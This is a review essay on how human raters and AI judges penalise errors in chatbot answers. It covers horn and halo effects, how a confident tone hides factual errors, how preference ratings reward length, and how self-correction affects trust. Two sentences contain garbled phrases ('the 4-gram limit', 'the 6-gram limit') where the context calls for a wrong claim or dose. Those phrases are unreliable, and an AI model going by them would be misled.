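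The AI judges penalised errors much less when they compared texts. In a second task, Sun and colleagues replaced the picture with the correct description. People's scores changed little, to 26 for a wrong gender and 38 for a wrong colour. GPT-4o's scores rose by about 30 points, to 70 and 79, and Doubao's rose to 44 and 62. A developer who used GPT-4o this way would greatly underestimate how much people penalise the same error.

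*Label Over Logic?* (2026) includes the missing control and tests newer models. People and AI judges rated the logical accuracy of comments, some of which contained a fallacy. People rated unlabelled comments 3.87 on average when they had no fallacy and 1.47 points lower when they had one. A fallacy lowered ratings by 1.28 points when a label attributed the comment to an AI, but by only 0.42 when the label attributed it to a human. Because unlabelled comments lost the most, the human label seems to have made people more lenient, and there is no sign that the AI label made them harsher. The gap between the two labels still looks similar to what Dietvorst's forecasting experiments suggested, which is that people might judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's.

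For comments with the AI label, Gemini 2.5 Flash took off 1.17 points for the fallacy, GPT-5.2 took off 0.65 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took off 0.49, all less than people did. The question was about logic alone, so these figures are close to the direct penalty for the fallacy, but they don't show how many points the comment would have lost in an overall rating.

### Wrong answers that look right

The largest recent experiment with a correct version for comparison found much smaller losses. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the versions were wrong. In these, the chatbot recommended watering the plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight, multiplied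 the force by the mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg twice a day. Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds.

Raters scored correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong answers 3.63. The gap is 0.16 standard deviations, so if the ratings follow a bell curve, a correct answer should be rated above a wrong one about 55% of the time. For trust in the chatbot, the gap was 0.08 standard deviations, which lowers that figure to 52%. These differences are tiny, given that the wrong answers were wrong on the main point and one of them could have harmed a patient.

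Many of the screenshots also included a sign of how confident the chatbot was. Accuracy ratings were 0.15 points higher when it signalled high rather than low confidence. Whether the answer was right made a difference of the same size.

Warren and colleagues then told everyone whether the answer had been correct. The gap in trust between people given a right answer and people given a wrong one grew from 0.08 to 1.94 standard deviations. With a gap that large, a random person from the first group would trust the chatbot more than a random person from the second about 91% of the time. Some of the increase may have come from people who trusted the chatbot more after learning that their answer was right, so it may overstate the trust lost because of the error. Still, most of the gap appeared only after people were told whether the answer was correct.

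Unlike these people, a rater who produces preference labels sees two answers side by side. If one gives 100 mg and the other 500 mg, the contradiction might prompt the rater to check. Wu and Aji's crowd raters also saw answers side by side, but this doesn't seem to have helped them much.

Other recent studies don't establish how much one error lowers a rating. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. It relates the votes to formatting, length and language, but not to factual errors. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners who made charts with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5, although the charts had 2.4 design flaws on average. That fits the idea that people don't penalize flaws they don't recognize, but the study doesn't show how they would have rated flawless charts.

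*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared people's reactions to a chatbot's factual errors, hallucinations (invented information) and biased answers. Their ratings of severity did not differ significantly, but they were more willing to trust the chatbot again after a factual error than after either of the others. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied a human adviser who helped people choose courses. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable, but people trusted the adviser less if the adviser had first missed an invalid course. A noticed mistake can evidently reduce trust even when the final product is sound, but we don't yet know whether this applies to a chatbot that corrects itself.

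### Replies that failed to appear

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, report a much larger figure: an error in a model's first reply lowered its rating by about 56 points out of 100. But these errors were technical failures, not mistakes in an answer. The participant saw a message such as "Sorry, there has been an error generating the response" instead of a reply.

The study had 530 people in 52 countries talk to four models at once and rate each conversation. A typical conversation scored about 60, and one that began with a failure scored about 5. If the first failure came later, the average loss was 8.5 points, and it was close to zero if that failure came in the third reply or after. People may have forgiven a model that had already been useful. They could also choose which models to keep talking to, so late failures may have happened mostly to models they already liked. Each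 model that failed in its first reply also raised the other models' scores by 1.7 points.

The 56 points are useful mainly as a measure of the scale, since raters take off roughly that much when there is no answer at all. A mistake in an otherwise helpful reply should usually lower the rating by less. In the same study, each additional 100 characters in a model's opening reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, which gives it a 61% chance against an otherwise equal rival. Correct grammar had the same advantage with Wu and Aji's crowd. The length result is only an association, because Kirk and colleagues did not lengthen replies at random.

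### Which errors cost the most?

Apart from failed replies, the largest measured drops in rating came from errors that raters could check at once or were asked to look for: a wrong gender or colour beside a photograph, and a fallacy in a comment rated for its logic. Responses with severe errors also lost votes in real conversations. Major factual errors greatly lowered ratings from Wu and Aji's experts, but that result rests on few comparisons. Frequent spelling and grammar mistakes lowered ratings moderately among crowd raters and very sharply among the AI judges of 2023.

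Minor factual errors had little or no measurable effect on people's ratings, whether researchers planted them or found them in real answers. The wrong labetalol dose and the other wrong answers in Warren and colleagues' experiment had almost as little effect, so an error that barely lowers a rating can still be harmful. None of these experiments tested a single typo, such as "headahce", in an otherwise clean answer.

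## Does an error in one respect lower the scores for others?

Because an overall rating also includes the direct penalty, testing for a horn effect requires separate scores for things the error did not touch.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, came closer to testing this than most. They collected 900 texts that summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. Four language models had written most of them, and people had written the rest. One group of crowd workers marked each text "yes" or "no" for ten kinds of error:

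- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- overstepping a chatbot's role, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring instructions about format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

A different group scored each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score, with a regression of the form

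overall score ≈ b₀ − b₁e₁ − b₂e₂ − … − b₁₀e₁₀

Each e is 1 if the first group marked that error and 0 if not, and each b is the expected loss in points. They used Lasso, a method that shrinks all the weights and sets those with little support in the data to exactly zero.

Six kinds of error kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had by far the largest, although raters marked it in only about 2% of the texts. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller weights, although raters marked each of them in about 6%. Bad grammar or spelling had zero weight. In *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, Hosking (2024) attributes this to a lack of such errors in the data. Raters marked them in only about 1% of the texts, so the zero weight doesn't mean that people forgive typos.

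The small weight for factual errors is ambiguous too. The people marking errors were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but the people scoring quality were not. The scorers may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not minded much. The people marking errors also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and unreliable marks tend to shrink a weight. Each weight also combines the direct and spillover penalties.

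### An answer to a different prompt

Another part of the experiment bears more directly on the horn effect. Some raters saw two texts by the same model, one of them written for a different prompt. For example, a question about paracetamol might get a sound answer about descaling a kettle. The rater should mark that answer as irrelevant, but its facts are still accurate and it doesn't contradict itself.

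Hosking and colleagues included these pairs to check that raters were paying attention, and raters passed the check by giving the mismatched text the lower rating more than 97% of the time. They also rightly marked it more often for irrelevance and for misrepresenting the request, and about as often as the other text for repetition, refusal and formatting. But they also marked it more often for factual errors and self-contradictions, although the same model had written both texts and there was no reason to expect more of these errors in the mismatched one.

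The instructions covered this case. Raters were to judge each kind of error separately where possible. For example, a response that is correct but irrelevant should pass on factual accuracy and contradiction.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly decide a response is bad and then expect it to contain errors. That would be a horn effect, but the ratings could also have causes other than bias. Some raters may have misunderstood the criteria, taking "contradicts itself" to include contradicting the prompt. Others may have been unable to check the claims in a news summary, for example, because the article on the screen was not the one it summarised.

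If a bad impression affected the marks, it didn't affect all of them. The marks for repetition and refusal to answer, which raters can see at a glance, stayed the same, while the marks for factual errors, which take effort to check, went up. This resembles the weak form of the halo effect that Nisbett and Wilson described, in which people use a general impression to guess at what they don't know. An answer to the wrong question is about as bad as a response can be, so we can't infer much from this result about the effect of a single typo in a good response.

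### What did the error checklist change?

The people who marked errors from a list then gave an overall score. For almost every kind of error, their scores correlated more strongly with the marks than the scores of people who had never seen the list. Hosking and colleagues call this priming, meaning that asking raters to look for certain errors makes those errors count for more in the overall score.

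That is plausible, but some of the difference would have appeared even if the checklist had no influence. For example, a rater who wrongly believes that the 4-gram limit is an error will both mark a factual error and give a lower overall score, while a rater in the other group probably won't share the mistake. A better test would compare both groups' scores with error marks from a third group.

The checklist doesn't seem to have made raters harsher. The average score across the five sources of text was 3.59 among people who had used it and 3.65 among people who had not. In the paper's other experiment, on whether assertive wording hides errors, scores were higher with the checklist (3.60) than without it (3.53).

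### Do scores on separate criteria rise and fall together?

Several public datasets contain scores on separate criteria. As with Thorndike's officers, a correlation between these scores does not by itself prove a horn effect, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. Hard prompts and harsh raters can also make the scores correlate, even if no rater lets one criterion affect another.

For the HelpSteer2 dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people scored each of about 21,000 responses from 0 to 4 on five criteria. The table shows how closely helpfulness correlated with each of the other four in HelpSteer2 and in the original HelpSteer.

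| Criterion | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The figure of 0.94 is very high, but it can be explained without rater bias. Wang and colleagues point out that nearly all responses from newer models were coherent, so correctness became the main difference between helpful and unhelpful ones. A wrong answer is usually less helpful. The low figures for complexity and verbosity show that raters didn't give every criterion the same score, but neither quality is clearly good or bad, so a bad impression wouldn't necessarily lower those scores.

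Some of the 0.94 correlation may come from the raters' own errors. If their errors on correctness were unrelated to their errors on helpfulness, the correlation between the two sets of scores could not exceed the scores' reliability. In the final data, agreement between raters was about 0.79 on both criteria. For the average of three raters' scores, that implies a reliability of roughly 3 × 0.79/(1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92, slightly below the observed correlation. The calculation is rough and the difference is small. Even if the difference is real, it may only mean that raters who wrongly thought a claim was false marked the response down on both criteria, which would be consistent with that belief.

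OpenAI's summary ratings show a similar pattern. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that the scores for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality had an average internal consistency of 0.85, and that a single underlying quality explained them almost perfectly. With four criteria, 0.85 implies an average correlation of about 0.59 between pairs, well within the range of Thorndike's figures. They calculated this separately for each of the 19 models and other sources of summaries, so differences between good and bad models can't be the cause. But some summaries by the same model are better than others, and one of the four criteria was overall quality, which ought to correlate with the rest.

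Other datasets look less uniform. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) compared human ratings on different criteria for six kinds of text, including translations, dialogues and image captions. Most correlations were below 0.5. For texts generated from structured data, fluency ratings were only very weakly related to ratings of how much of the data the text covered. In translation, however, fluency and adequacy (whether the meaning survives) correlated at 0.69, which Sai and colleagues say justifies asking for a single overall score, as one major translation evaluation does.

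Most of these figures are Kendall correlations, which come out lower than ordinary (Pearson) correlations. If scores follow a bell curve, Kendall values of 0.3 and 0.5 correspond to Pearson values of about 0.45 and 0.71. Noise in the scores can also lower a correlation. One of the six datasets was *SummEval* (2020), in which each judge scored relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence on the same screen. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) reports that annotators who tried those four criteria struggled to tell them apart and hardly agreed with one another.

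A change in the correlation between two scores when the texts stay the same is more informative than any single correlation. *RankME* (2018) made this comparison with 100 short texts from each of three systems that turned structured data into sentences. Some crowd workers scored naturalness, informativeness and overall quality together, while others scored each in a separate task. On a six-point scale, the correlation between naturalness and quality was 0.54 when people scored them together and −0.01 when they scored them separately. The real relationship between the two can't have changed, so the task design must have affected the scores.

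This doesn't prove a halo effect. People who scored naturalness separately did not see the data that the text was supposed to express, while people who scored quality did. The correlation between informativeness and quality also rose from 0.00 to 0.54 when people scored them separately, which is hard to explain if separation only removes a halo effect. The researchers suggest that the separate scores were correlated because raters saw the data for both.

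Residual halo is a better measure than a raw correlation. It is the correlation that remains after a statistical model has accounted for real differences in quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) estimates it for essay scores, but even residual halo cannot show whether a particular error lowered a particular score.

### One error is evidence of others

The best defence of raters who become suspicious after one error is that the error is evidence about the reliability of whoever or whatever wrote the answer. A wrong dose, for example, gives a rater reason to doubt the answer's other claims.

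Suppose half of all answers come from a source that gets 5% of its claims wrong, and half from one that gets 40% wrong. A rater who can't tell the sources apart should expect 22.5% of the claims in an answer to be wrong. The rater now checks one claim at random and finds that it's wrong. The careless source makes such errors eight times as often, so the odds are 8 to 1 that it wrote the answer. The expected error rate for the remaining claims becomes

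8/9 × 40% + 1/9 × 5% ≈ 36%

More generally, suppose the average error rate is m, the variance in error rates between sources is v, and each source makes its errors independently. One wrong claim then raises the expected error rate for the source's other claims from m to m + v/m. An error is therefore a reason to doubt the other claims only if error rates differ between sources. If every source got 22.5% of its claims wrong, v would be zero and one error would not change the expected rate for the rest. If the two sources got 2% and 6% wrong, one error would raise the expected rate only from 4% to 5%.

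A typo is weaker evidence of other errors than a wrong claim is. If the careless source in the first example makes typos twice as often as the careful one, a typo raises the expected error rate from 22.5% to about 28%. If both make typos equally often, the expected rate should not change.

Correct claims are also evidence about the rest of a response. A rater who finds one wrong claim and then checks five others, all correct, should expect about 21% of the remaining claims to be wrong. That is slightly less than the rater should have expected before checking anything, so the evidence no longer justifies unusual suspicion.

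Errors in AI answers seem to cluster. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) examined 111 answers in which a language model stated a wrong fact and then made further claims. In 92.5% of them, at least one later claim was also wrong. When the researchers replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and had the model continue, the figure fell to 48.1%. Replacing it with a different wrong fact lowered the figure by about as much, so the later errors did not appear simply because the first fact was false. The questions were also obscure, and the models got only 2 of the 111 facts right when asked for them on their own. The researchers deliberately chose answers with further claims, so the 92.5% figure doesn't show how often one error accompanies another in ordinary use.

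People also seem somewhat selective in what they infer from a mistake. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) models how seeing an AI answer one question changes people's beliefs about how it will do on another. A wrong answer about chemistry is likely to change their beliefs about a question on metabolism, whereas a right answer about a sitcom has little effect on what they expect in arithmetic. People doubt the model on harder questions after it gets an easy one wrong, but they infer little when it gets an easy one right. This looks more like sensible inference than a general bad impression, though the paper covers separate questions, not the parts of one response.

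### What would count as bias?

Suppose a rater notices the 6-gram limit in the paracetamol answer. The rater can fairly trust the unchecked claims less, especially other claims about doses, and can fairly call the whole answer less helpful, because a reader can't safely rely on it. But the wrong dose doesn't make the list of warning symptoms less clearly written, so a lower clarity score for that list would be unfair. So would a lower accuracy score for a claim the rater knows is correct. A rater can also be biased by overreacting to an error, for example by acting as if the expected error rate were 80% when the error justifies only 36%.

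By this standard, the extra self-contradictions that raters marked in the mismatched answers are more suspicious than the extra factual errors. A model that answers the wrong question may well be malfunctioning, which is some reason to doubt its facts. But raters can find self-contradictions just by reading the answer, without inferring anything, so they had little excuse for marking extra ones unless they misunderstood the criterion.

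A fairly simple experiment could separate inference from bias. Raters would be randomly assigned to see the clean paracetamol answer, the copy with the typo, or the copy with the wrong dose clearly flagged. All would score the unchanged list of symptoms for accuracy and clarity, and half of each group would also see proof that every item is correct. If the error lowered accuracy scores only among raters without the proof, that would point to inference. If it also lowered them among raters with the proof, or lowered clarity scores, that would be a horn effect. The experimenters should wait until the end to ask which errors people noticed, because asking earlier could change the scores.

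Nobody seems to have published this experiment on AI responses. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with two experiments testing ways to explain a chatbot's claims about visitors to a shopping website. In the first, 90 people rated ten correct claims. In the second, another 90 rated the same ten claims after the researchers had put errors in four of them, for instance by changing "1,844 times higher" to "over 2,000 times higher". A third of each group saw no explanation, a third saw computer code, and a third saw the steps of the analysis beside each claim, with any errors highlighted in red. The ratings ran from −3 to +3.

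| Average rating | No explanation | Code | Analysis steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims, when all ten were correct | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Correct claims, when four others were wrong | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Chatbot's reliability, when all ten claims were correct | 1.10 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| Chatbot's reliability, when four were wrong | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |

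People who saw no explanation rated the wrong claims as more accurate than the correct ones, so we can't learn from them how noticing an error affects other ratings. People who saw the analysis steps clearly noticed the errors. They rated the chatbot's reliability 1.83 points lower than their counterparts in the first experiment, yet they rated the correct claims no lower. They seem to have trusted the chatbot less without marking down the claims they could see were correct.

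This is evidence against the crudest kind of horn effect, but only when raters have proof in front of them, which they usually don't. Law and colleagues recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, and the average for correct claims covers ten claims in the first experiment but only six in the second. Participants rated each claim only for accuracy, so the experiments can't show whether an error in one claim makes the others seem less clearly written.

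## Which errors do raters notice, and what happens when an answer admits doubt?

Raters can't penalize an error they don't notice, as the wrong answers in Warren and colleagues' experiment showed. To measure how often raters notice errors, researchers have to know where the errors are, either by planting them or by checking the answers more thoroughly than the raters did.

### Errors in a confident tone

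In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether the tone of an answer affects how many errors people find. They gave five language models hidden instructions to write in a cautious, uncertain tone, as if unfamiliar with the topic, in an authoritative, persuasive tone, in simple language, or in complex language. Together with responses in the models' normal style, this produced 1,500 texts.

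As before, one group of crowd workers scored overall quality and another marked errors. A third group rated how assertive and complex the language was. For each kind of error, the researchers also checked 300 texts themselves to estimate how common it really was. The table shows the percentage of texts in which the crowd marked each kind of error, followed by the percentage in which the researchers found it. It excludes refusals.

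| Kind of error | Normal tone | Cautious tone | Assertive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 4.3 / 20.3 | 7.1 / 12.5 | 2.2 / 24.6 |
| Misrepresents the request | 5.0 / 15.2 | 8.5 / 14.6 | 2.6 / 19.3 |
| Irrelevant material | 6.3 / 10.2 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 3.9 / 5.3 |
| Repetition | 3.2 / 5.1 | 2.3 / 4.2 | 1.2 / 10.5 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.2 / 1.7 | 2.7 / 2.1 | 0.3 / 1.8 |

Even if every factual error they marked was real, the crowd raters caught only about a fifth of the factual errors in texts with a normal tone and about a tenth of those in assertive texts. In cautious texts they may have caught more than half. Their figures for irrelevant material, which a reader can spot without looking anything up, were closer to the researchers' figures.

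The crowdworkers were supposed to look up facts, but they probably had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for marking errors in a pair of texts, and their typical pay was more than £13 an hour. This implies that they typically spent less than three minutes reading both texts and checking each for seven kinds of error.

Tone also misled the crowd about accuracy. They marked the most factual errors in the cautious texts, where the researchers found the fewest. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cautious texts tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

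The researchers' own error rates are rough, because their percentages imply that they checked only about 50 to 60 texts in each tone. The rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two extra texts with errors, which is too few to conclude that assertive texts contained more mistakes. The researchers also knew what they were testing and may have checked the assertive texts more closely. But the crowd raters marked errors half as often in assertive texts as in normal ones, and there is no sign that the assertive texts were more accurate.

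Assertive texts also got better overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality, and the cautious texts scored lowest. This doesn't prove that raters reward confidence for its own sake, because they rated how "assertive and persuasive" a text was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one. Many of the cautious texts were also less useful. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, replied that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin instead.

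If raters do reward confidence, training on their ratings should make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other four models at any given level of quality. Command 52B, a Cohere model trained on preference scores but not through RLHF, sounded the least assertive for its quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways, including size. Command 52B also had the highest average quality score, so a modest tone doesn't rule out good ratings.

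### Broken requirements and wrong facts

A small pilot study suggests that most people miss a broken instruction, even though they could find it by comparing the answer with the request. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 21 people three responses from an AI assistant, each for a different scenario. One response was correct, one broke a requirement stated in the scenario, and one contradicted a supplied source. Six people found the broken requirement, and only one found the factual error.

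With so few people, this is only weak evidence that broken requirements are easier to find than factual errors. If both were equally easy to find, a split at least this uneven would occur between 6% and 13% of the time, depending on whether the person who found the factual error also found the other one. But the difference makes sense, because finding the factual error meant consulting a separate source.

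Because so few people found the factual error, Zheng and colleagues used only broken requirements as errors in their main study. Each of the 180 participants saw two faulty responses and one correct one. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive. The responses were about 200 words long, with the list of requirements shown alongside. Participants could accept the response or choose paragraphs to change and write a request to the assistant.

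Participants named the error in writing for 34% of the faulty responses. When the researchers explained the errors at the end, participants said they had noticed 45% of them.

| What people said about the error afterwards | Faulty responses | Kept the faulty paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed it | 162 | 24% |
| Suspected a problem but couldn't identify it | 84 | 90% |
| Noticed no problem | 114 | 92% |

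A vague suspicion therefore made almost no difference to what people did. However, people were reporting from memory, and someone who had rejected the paragraph for another reason may have been more likely to claim they had noticed the error.

The conversation before the answer also affected how many errors people found. Half the participants first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading the response, compared with 81 for the other half, and accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39%. They were less likely to name an error about something the assistant had asked about (23%) than one about something else (37%). Each error appeared equally often in these two roles, so differences between the errors can't explain this. Being asked the right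 questions seems to have convinced people that the assistant had dealt with that part of the task.

### Do people learn which assistant to doubt?

Seeing many of a model's answers may do little to make raters better at judging it, because they seldom find out which answers were right, and people seem to learn very little without that information.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the experiment with the hardest test, the assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth conversation,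 it always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence.

The table shows how often it changed the student's mind in that last conversation.

| The assistant's record in the first four conversations | Students learned the right answer each time | Students got no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

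With feedback, students learned to distrust the assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, although they had started out 95% confident on average in the right answer. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so it isn't evidence that a bad record made the assistant more convincing.

In an earlier experiment, the last question was among those students were least sure about. Without feedback, students adopted the assistant's answer 89% of the time if the assistant had always been wrong before, and 90% if it had always been right.

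Whether the assistant was right made some difference to students. In their first conversation, on a question they felt confident about, it persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they knew least about, it was no more persuasive when it was right. A rater who knows something about the subject therefore has some protection against wrong answers.

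The assistant's arguments seem to have mattered a great deal. When the source was always wrong and students got no feedback, it persuaded 48% of those who conversed with it, but only 16% of those who got a one-line hint with the same wrong answer and no reasons. An AI answer that a rater scores lies somewhere between these cases. It usually gives reasons, but the rater can't question it, and the developer hasn't told the model to defend a falsehood as persuasively as possible. The 48% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often raters accept wrong answers. But practice without feedback is unlikely to teach a rater which model makes more mistakes.

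### Seeing an error and leaving it

People sometimes knowingly leave an error uncorrected, as in the 24% of cases in Zheng and colleagues' study. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people are more likely to do this when the error comes from an AI.

In one study, researchers asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. The teachers also saw a list showing which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, the exercise had four correct answers and deserved an 8. For others, it had one correct answer and deserved a 2. A label attributed the proposed grade to either a colleague or an AI system.

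When the proposed grade was too low, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade when the label named a colleague and 1.58 points when it named an AI. Adjusting for differences between the teachers widened the gap to 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague figure. When the proposed grade was too high, the averages were 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could be due to chance.

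The experiment tests how willing teachers are to overrule a grade. Despite the paper's title, they didn't have to detect anything, because the list made the fair grade easy to work out. The proposed 5 seems to have influenced them whoever it came from, since a 3-point error still left their grades well over a point from the fair one.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the AI label's effect to a belief that the AI was competent. This is doubtful, because on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, and they gave those ratings only after choosing a grade. The teachers were also judging a student's work, so the study is weak evidence of how people rate an AI's own writing. It is more relevant to raters who review a score that an AI judge has already given.

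### What people say they value

Nearly everyone says they care about accuracy, so choosing raters who say they do may not solve the problem. In PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues later followed up, people rated how important various qualities of an AI response were to them, from 0 to 100. "Factual and informative" averaged 88.7, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. The same people then talked to AI models and used a 1-to-100 scale to score up to four responses to each opening message.

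Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared these statements with 29,347 of the scores, given by 1,396 people to 21 models. For each response they estimated

score = c + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂x₁₂ + m + p + error

Here c is a constant for the conversation, so the formula compares only responses to the same message. The x terms are 12 features of the text measured by a program, m adjusts for which model wrote the response, and p adjusts for where it appeared on the screen. Each b is the change in score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, if the other features stay the same.

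| Feature of the response | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence (not cut off or repetitive) | +1.58 |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with the scores, although the survey never asked about it. Longer answers may be more informative, and people also perceived them as more factual. Someone who sincerely tries to reward accuracy but can't check it may therefore end up rewarding length.

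How closely people's scores match their stated priorities also depends on how researchers measure each quality. Chen and colleagues first measured each quality by a feature of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalized words for "factual and informative". On average across the qualities, people who considered a quality more important didn't give noticeably more weight to its matching feature. But when the researchers used other participants' opinions of each model instead, people who cared more about a quality did give relatively higher scores to models that others considered strong on it. People's stated priorities were therefore related to their scores through the qualities people perceived in the models. None of the 12 text features measured whether a response was correct, so the analysis can't show how much the scores followed real accuracy.

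### Answers that admit their limits

A model that can't avoid errors could at least warn users about them. Several studies suggest that people don't reward this, but the studies define admitting doubt in very different ways.

Li and colleagues analyzed Arena votes and highlighted nine groups of requests, including creative writing and factual questions. In all nine, admitting limits was among the three properties voters valued least. Voters disliked it most in response to unsafe requests and in casual conversation or questions about values. In these comparisons, an answer that admits limits may often fail to give people what they asked for.

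Li and colleagues also tried to lower models' ratings deliberately. They instructed four models to display the three properties that people valued least for each kind of request. These usually included admitting limits. Two of the researchers then compared the models' answers to 80 questions with GPT-4-Turbo's. GPT-3.5-Turbo's win rate fell from 24% to 4%, but a Llama 2 model's fell only from 35% to 32.5%. The instructions combined several properties, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from admitting limits.

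Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found in "Relying on the Unreliable" (2024) that the people whose choices appear in preference datasets used to train models were biased against texts that expressed uncertainty. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people also rated an answer as less accurate when the chatbot signalled low rather than high confidence.

Refusals and disclaimers went with lower PRISM scores, but cautions and caveats made almost no difference (+0.05, standard error 0.16), so a large penalty for them is unlikely. These phrases are only a rough measure of doubt, because a caution like "consult your doctor" doesn't admit that the answer might be wrong.

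An answer can also give reasons it might be wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people with a high-school education problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers. Few could solve the problems themselves, and half of the answers were wrong. Each person judged eight answers and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Some saw only the answer, some also saw an argument for it, and some saw arguments for and against it. The last column below is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

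| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and reasons for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and reasons for and against it | 68% | 47% |

People who saw reasons on both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw one-sided reasons, but also fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with both sides and 58.3% with one. Each group had only 25 people, so all of these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, a developer who measures success by how often people accept an answer would prefer the one-sided explanation, even though it helps people less.

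### When a chatbot corrects itself

Admitting an error can also help a chatbot's reputation. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly bot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The claim was later corrected by Drew itself, by an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or by a web page.

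| Who corrected the error | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally, but people trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself. The differences in trust were about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Some participants said they saw checking and correcting one's own statements as a sign of honesty.

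Sen and Lee's experiment can't support their conclusion that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility. They measured trust only at the end, and every participant saw both an error and a correction. We therefore don't know whether Drew's score of 5.59 would have been higher without the error, or what it would have been if nobody had corrected the claim. Judging by Warren and colleagues' results, many people would probably never have noticed the error without a correction.

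Sen and Lee describe an experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues that offers some evidence on the missing comparison. Participants saw agents that corrected their own errors as more humanlike and capable than agents that made none. This resembles the pratfall effect, in which a blunder made an impressive quiz candidate more likeable. But the experiment concerned agents helping with a task, and an agent can seem more capable without having written the better answer.

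### Why can admitting an error both hurt and help?

One explanation is that people mind an admitted limit less when they still get an answer. "I can't give medical advice" doesn't help someone with a headache, so it's reasonable to rate it below a useful answer. A warning to take less paracetamol if you have liver disease adds to the answer. This could explain why refusals lowered scores in PRISM while cautions did not, and why admitting limits did so badly in Arena votes. It can't explain why merely signalling low confidence reduced accuracy ratings in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

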